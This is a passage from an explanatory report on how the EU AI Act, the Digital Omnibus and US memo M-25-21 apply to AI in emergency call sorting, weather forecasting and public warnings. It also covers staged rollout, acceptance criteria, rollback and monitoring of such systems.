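The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and may widen point 2. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is no longer a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. The draft guidelines, published two months earlier, exclude systems that are "merely supportive" or informational. The final guidelines may have to revise this exclusion, because a faulty display of flooded roads could endanger drivers even though it only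 informs them.

Annex III does not cover a tool that draws public maps for social media, but transparency duties under Article 50 may apply. Most of these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of image generators must mark their output so that software can detect it. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) reports that certain generators already on the market have until December 2 to comply.

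An agency that publishes a "deepfake" must also disclose that AI generated or altered it. The Act's definition includes AI images that resemble existing places and would falsely appear authentic, so a convincing but invented flood map might qualify. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A label would show readers that AI made a map, but not which towns on the map were real.

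### The duties in Articles 9 to 15

High-risk systems have to meet seven groups of requirements. The last column applies each of them to a call-sorting tool.

| Article | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand | Decide in advance how many life-threatening calls the tool may rank as routine |
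| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Include children, strong accents and bad phone lines |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before release and keep it current | Record the design, data and test results of each version |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Store each call's category, time and model version |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limits | Warn that the tool does badly when two people speak at once |
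| 14 | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | Let a dispatcher move up a call that the tool ranked low |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep the tool working when a storm brings ten times the usual calls |

Much of this resembles the evidence in an assurance case, but the Act sets no number for "appropriate" accuracy. Providers of tools under point 5(d) assess their own compliance without an outside body, so a call center that buys a compliant tool cannot assume that an independent engineer has examined it. The call center's own duties include assigning competent people to oversee the tool and suspending its use if it seems to present a risk.

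Technical standards should eventually explain how to meet these requirements, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

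The Omnibus postponed the duties partly because of the missing standards. Duties for Annex III uses now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the underlying obligations have not changed.

Systems in service before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives vendors a reason to install tools before that date and then avoid major improvements. The original Act limited the problem by requiring existing systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030. However, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it is unclear whether the Omnibus delays the dates for public authorities.

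### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) is a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), usually called M-25-21. It took effect on April 3, 2025, and binds US federal agencies such as NOAA, but not the states, counties and school districts that run most 911 centers and issue many local alerts.

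The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including health and public safety. As in the EU, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

The list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes safety-critical functions of emergency services and critical infrastructure, and weapon detection in law enforcement. An agency official who thinks a use on the list does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

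The list includes translation only when the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. A translated tornado warning fits neither description well, because residents, not the agency, decide how to respond. It may still be high-impact under the general definition, since publishing a warning is an agency action that affects safety. If nobody reviews the translation first, the AI's output is the main basis for what the agency tells Spanish speakers to do.

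Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact uses:

- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency without access to a vendor's model can send it test cases and examine the results.
- Complete an impact assessment, which covers the effects of using and of not using the AI. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
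- Monitor performance and look for harmful effects after deployment.
- Train the people who operate the system.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The memorandum recognizes that some safety mechanisms have to act before a person could approve them.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

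The appeals requirement suits a refused benefit far better than a flood that a warning system failed to predict. The other requirements suit warning systems reasonably well, but they do not set a maximum miss rate or require the independent reviewer to come from outside the agency.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." Safely discontinuing a warning tool requires a working fallback.

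A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer has certified them, but they must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

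Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Readers can use it to find out which tools an agency has and how it classifies them. A warning tool's errors could be harmful even if the inventory does not list the tool as high-impact, because the agency may have based that classification on a finding that forecasters rely mainly on other information.

An agency could test that conclusion by replaying 100 past storms to two groups of forecasters, giving one group the model's real advice and the other altered advice, and comparing their warnings. If the altered advice changed the decision in 40 storms, the model would be hard to describe as minor background information.

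The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply to the three tools. The American entries assume that a federal agency uses them.

| Tool | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call sorter | High-risk | Presumed high-impact if the function is safety-critical |
| Weather model that advises forecasters | Usually not high-risk | High-impact if its output is a principal basis for warnings |
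| Public map generator | Not high-risk, but transparency duties may apply | Unlikely for routine weather, but possible for an evacuation map |

### From testing to operational use

These rules leave an agency to decide how to bring a model into service. A cautious agency exposes the public to the model in stages, because each stage can reveal faults that the previous stage could not.

| Stage | What it adds | What it can miss |
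|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Results on many past events, quickly and cheaply | Late data, broken feeds and the behavior of forecasters |
| Parallel running | Results on live data while the old system still makes the decisions | How forecasters would act on the output |
| Forecaster trial | Whether the output improves people's decisions | Fatigue and pressure in a real emergency |
| Experimental release | Problems that outside users encounter | Rare events that do not occur during the period |
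| Operational use | Performance under full demand | Slow deterioration, unless someone keeps measuring it |

Parallel running often takes longer than agencies expect, because only the events on which the two systems disagree help show which is better. Suppose an office has 20 floods a year and the old and new systems give different answers on six of them, which makes 12 disagreements in two years. If the systems were equally good, the new one would be right in at least nine of the 12 about 7% of the time, so nine would be suggestive but weak evidence that it is better. Ten or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The office also has to compare false alarms, since a system that warned every day would be right in every disagreement over floods.

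The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System gradually. It began publishing experimental forecasts in October 2023, then made the single-forecast version operational on February 25, 2025, and the ensemble on July 1. Forecasters elsewhere in Europe therefore had about 16 months to compare the single-forecast version with the physics-based model in live weather before it became operational. That is long enough to notice common faults, but it included only one complete Atlantic hurricane season.

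ECMWF kept its physics-based model running alongside the new AI system. This preserves an independent forecast and the option of going back. The AI system also depends on the physics-based model for now, because it starts from an analysis that the model helps to produce.

NOAA announced on December 17, 2025 that its AI global models were operational. Besides the hybrid ensemble described earlier, the launch included a single-forecast model and an AI ensemble. NOAA's developers started from Google's GraphCast and trained it further on NOAA's analyses. The single-forecast model uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. NOAA reported that it forecast tropical cyclone tracks with smaller errors at longer lead times, but disclosed that the first version was worse at forecasting cyclone intensity.

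It can be reasonable to approve a model with a known weakness. A ban on any decline in performance would have denied forecasters the better track forecasts, while a single average score could have hidden the poorer intensity forecasts. It is sensible to approve the model for tracks and tell forecasters to use other models for intensity. A launch announcement is a weak way to tell them, because some may never have read it. Display software could put the warning beside every AI intensity forecast, or leave those forecasts out.

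### Experimental labels, acceptance criteria and rollback

Providers label a product experimental to warn users that it may change or fail and to invite them to report problems. The label works best for people who can check the product against other information, which forecasters can do but residents usually cannot.

Labels also get lost when someone crops a map or copies its text into a message, and the Missoula map never had one. An agency should therefore put the label inside the image and keep experimental products out of systems that send alerts automatically. It should also set an end date for any trial. The National Weather Service's experimental translation site has carried real warnings, and readers who depend on it cannot treat it as a trial.

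Acceptance criteria are the results a system must achieve before it moves to the next stage. As with any test, the agency should set them before it sees the results. For a flood model, the criteria might include:

- fewer missed floods than present practice, with no more than 10% extra false alarms
- no increase in misses in any group of basins that has enough floods to measure
- a forecast within ten minutes on at least 99% of storm days
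- a successful switch to the fallback during a drill.

The second criterion keeps good results on flat terrain from hiding a decline in the mountains. The last two criteria test the service around the model, which can fail even if the forecasts are excellent.

A rollback plan explains how to return to the previous system. It should name the person who can order the rollback at any hour, and staff should practice it. The agency has to keep both the old software and its inputs available, at least until the new model has been through a season of severe weather. If a new radar format arrived with the new model, the old model may be unable to read the data.

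### Changes that reopen an approval

Approval applies to one version of a system in one setting. M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification", which includes a change in context that makes earlier evaluations misleading, even if the code is unchanged.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or a vendor update | The new version fails on cases the old one handled | Every past event in the test set, including old successes |
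| New input data | The inputs no longer resemble those used in training | Calibration, false alarms and behavior when data are missing |
| New region or hazard | The old test says little about the new conditions | The claim, the data and the miss rate for the new conditions |
| New use | More now depends on the same output | The whole assurance case and the legal class |
| Fewer or less experienced staff | Reviewers catch fewer errors | The reviewers' performance on planted errors |

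A retrained model can detect more events overall but miss some that the old version caught. Suppose the old version flagged 90 of 120 past floods and the new one flags 96. The new version might flag 14 floods that the old one missed, but miss eight that the old one flagged. If all eight are in one valley, residents there are worse off, and forecasters who had learned to trust the old version there may be slow to notice.

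Input changes can be harder to spot because they often look like improvements. Suppose an upgrade raises radar rainfall estimates by 10%, correcting a long-standing bias. A flood model trained on the old estimates had learned to allow for that bias, so after the upgrade it would respond to 1.9 inches of rain as it used to respond to about 2.1. The more accurate data would cause more false alarms until someone retrained or recalibrated the model. AI weather models have the same problem whenever a weather center upgrades the analysis they start from.

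Under the EU AI Act, an organization that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. A call center that used a general chatbot to rank emergency calls to 112 would become the chatbot's provider in this way. The Omnibus strengthened such organizations' access to information by requiring the original provider to share known limitations and failure modes and to give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

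### Monitoring and withdrawal

A warning office can measure some things every day, such as late forecasts, missing inputs, impossible values and how often the AI model disagrees with the physics-based one. These figures can reveal a broken system within hours. The miss rate matters more, but it takes much longer to measure.

Suppose an office approved a model that misses 25% of floods. It expects five misses in the next 20 floods and decides to withdraw the model if there are nine or more. If the miss rate has not changed, there is a 4% chance that the office will withdraw the model anyway. If the miss rate has doubled to 50%, there is a 75% chance that the office will withdraw it. Lowering the limit to eight misses would raise that chance to 87%, but would also raise the chance of withdrawing an unchanged model to 10%. With 20 floods a year, the office would need about a year to apply either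 rule.

A single missed flood is therefore poor evidence that such a model has become worse, even if the flood was disastrous. It may still justify withdrawal if the investigation finds a cause that the assurance case did not consider. For example, if the model ignored a gauge that had changed its units from inches to millimeters, it could miss the next flood for the same reason. The office should immediately stop using the model on creeks with such gauges.

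Several other findings justify suspending a system before anyone has counted 20 floods:

- It produces physically impossible forecasts, or continues to show "no flood" after losing its data.
- The vendor has changed the model without notice.
- Staff are using it outside the approved area or for an unapproved purpose.
- A canceled or unapproved output has reached the public or the police.
- Reviewers fail to catch an agreed share of planted errors.

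Suspension can be partial. An office could stop a model's automatic alerts but keep its advice to forecasters, or stop using the model in one region. The office should restore full use only after repeating the tests whose results the fault has put in doubt.

In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The law firm Steptoe notes that these providers must still have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, but that the Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for that plan with guidance due by September 2, 2027. If general forecasting stays outside the high-risk class, the provider of a weather model that contributed to a fatal missed warning would not have this duty to report.

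### Gaps left by classes based on use

Classifying AI by its use is sensible because the same language model can write a birthday message or rank emergency calls, and only the second use needs strict evidence. A list of uses also lets developers know their duties before they sell anything.

The first difficulty is that both sets of rules exempt advisory tools if their influence on decisions is small enough, even though neither treats a person's involvement as enough to make a system safe. Developers and agencies judge that influence themselves, usually before anyone has measured it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that they will often underestimate it.

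Several AI tools can also influence a decision together. If a forecaster consults six AI models, each may fall short of being a principal basis for the warning, even if they share training data and all understate the wind. The draft EU guidelines partly address this by treating several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences an individual decision. That rule helps when a developer has split up a single product, but probably not when the models come from six different organizations.

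Informal use by staff is a more serious gap. The AI Act mostly relies on the purpose a provider declares, and M-25-21 relies on agencies to identify their own uses. Neither works well when an employee uses a chatbot during a storm without telling anyone. The county official behind the Alabama hurricane graphic was outside both systems, and M-25-21 would not have applied to him even if he had reported his use.

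Federal agencies had to write policies on acceptable uses of generative AI by December 29, 2025, 270 days after the memorandum. The Missoula office posted its map five days after that deadline. A policy cannot prevent errors like those in the map if nothing forces staff to follow it.

An agency can close much of this gap by controlling what it publishes instead of trying to find every tool its staff use. It could require someone to check the place names, times and instructions in every emergency graphic, however it was made. Publishing software could block a map whose labels do not match an official list. These checks would also catch human errors, and they would not depend on staff admitting to using AI.

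An addition to Annex III could cover AI that issues public emergency warnings, or whose output determines whether an agency issues one. This would follow the logic of point 5(d), which covers emergency dispatch, because a missed warning can be as deadly as an ambulance sent to the wrong street. Expanding the legal classes to cover all forecasting would be less targeted, since it would also include models used for everyday weather forecasts.

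### Whether heavier duties delay useful systems

Opponents of such additions argue that paperwork would keep better tools out of use while people die for lack of them. The Omnibus gives them some support, since in it the EU acknowledged that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The burden would be greatest for small emergency services, which have few engineers or lawyers. By contrast, EENA, the European association for the 112 emergency number, describes the Act in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* as a way to keep control of AI and prompt reflection, not as a set of rigid rules.

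Whether delaying a tool to test it saves lives overall depends on how long the tool will remain in use and how quickly the agency would notice that it was harmful. Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of being good, in which case it saves four lives a year, and a 10% chance of being bad, in which case it causes ten deaths a year. Using it at once saves an average of 2.6 lives a year (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10), or 13 over five years. If the agency first tests the tool for a year, and the tests are certain to expose a bad one, it saves nobody that year but an average of 3.6 lives in each of the next four, or 14.4 in total. Over three years, however, testing first would save 7.2 lives and immediate use 7.8.

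If the agency could instead use the tool immediately and be sure of detecting and withdrawing a harmful one after a year, it would save an average of 17 lives over the five years. This is the strongest argument for early release with close monitoring. It applies well to common events such as emergency calls, where a large center could detect a fault within weeks, but poorly to rare floods, because a year may contain too few of them to show that the tool is harmful.

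A call center can therefore reasonably test a tool for a few months, then introduce it to some of its dispatchers and measure the results on live calls, but a flood office needs more evidence from other regions and past storms before it starts using one.
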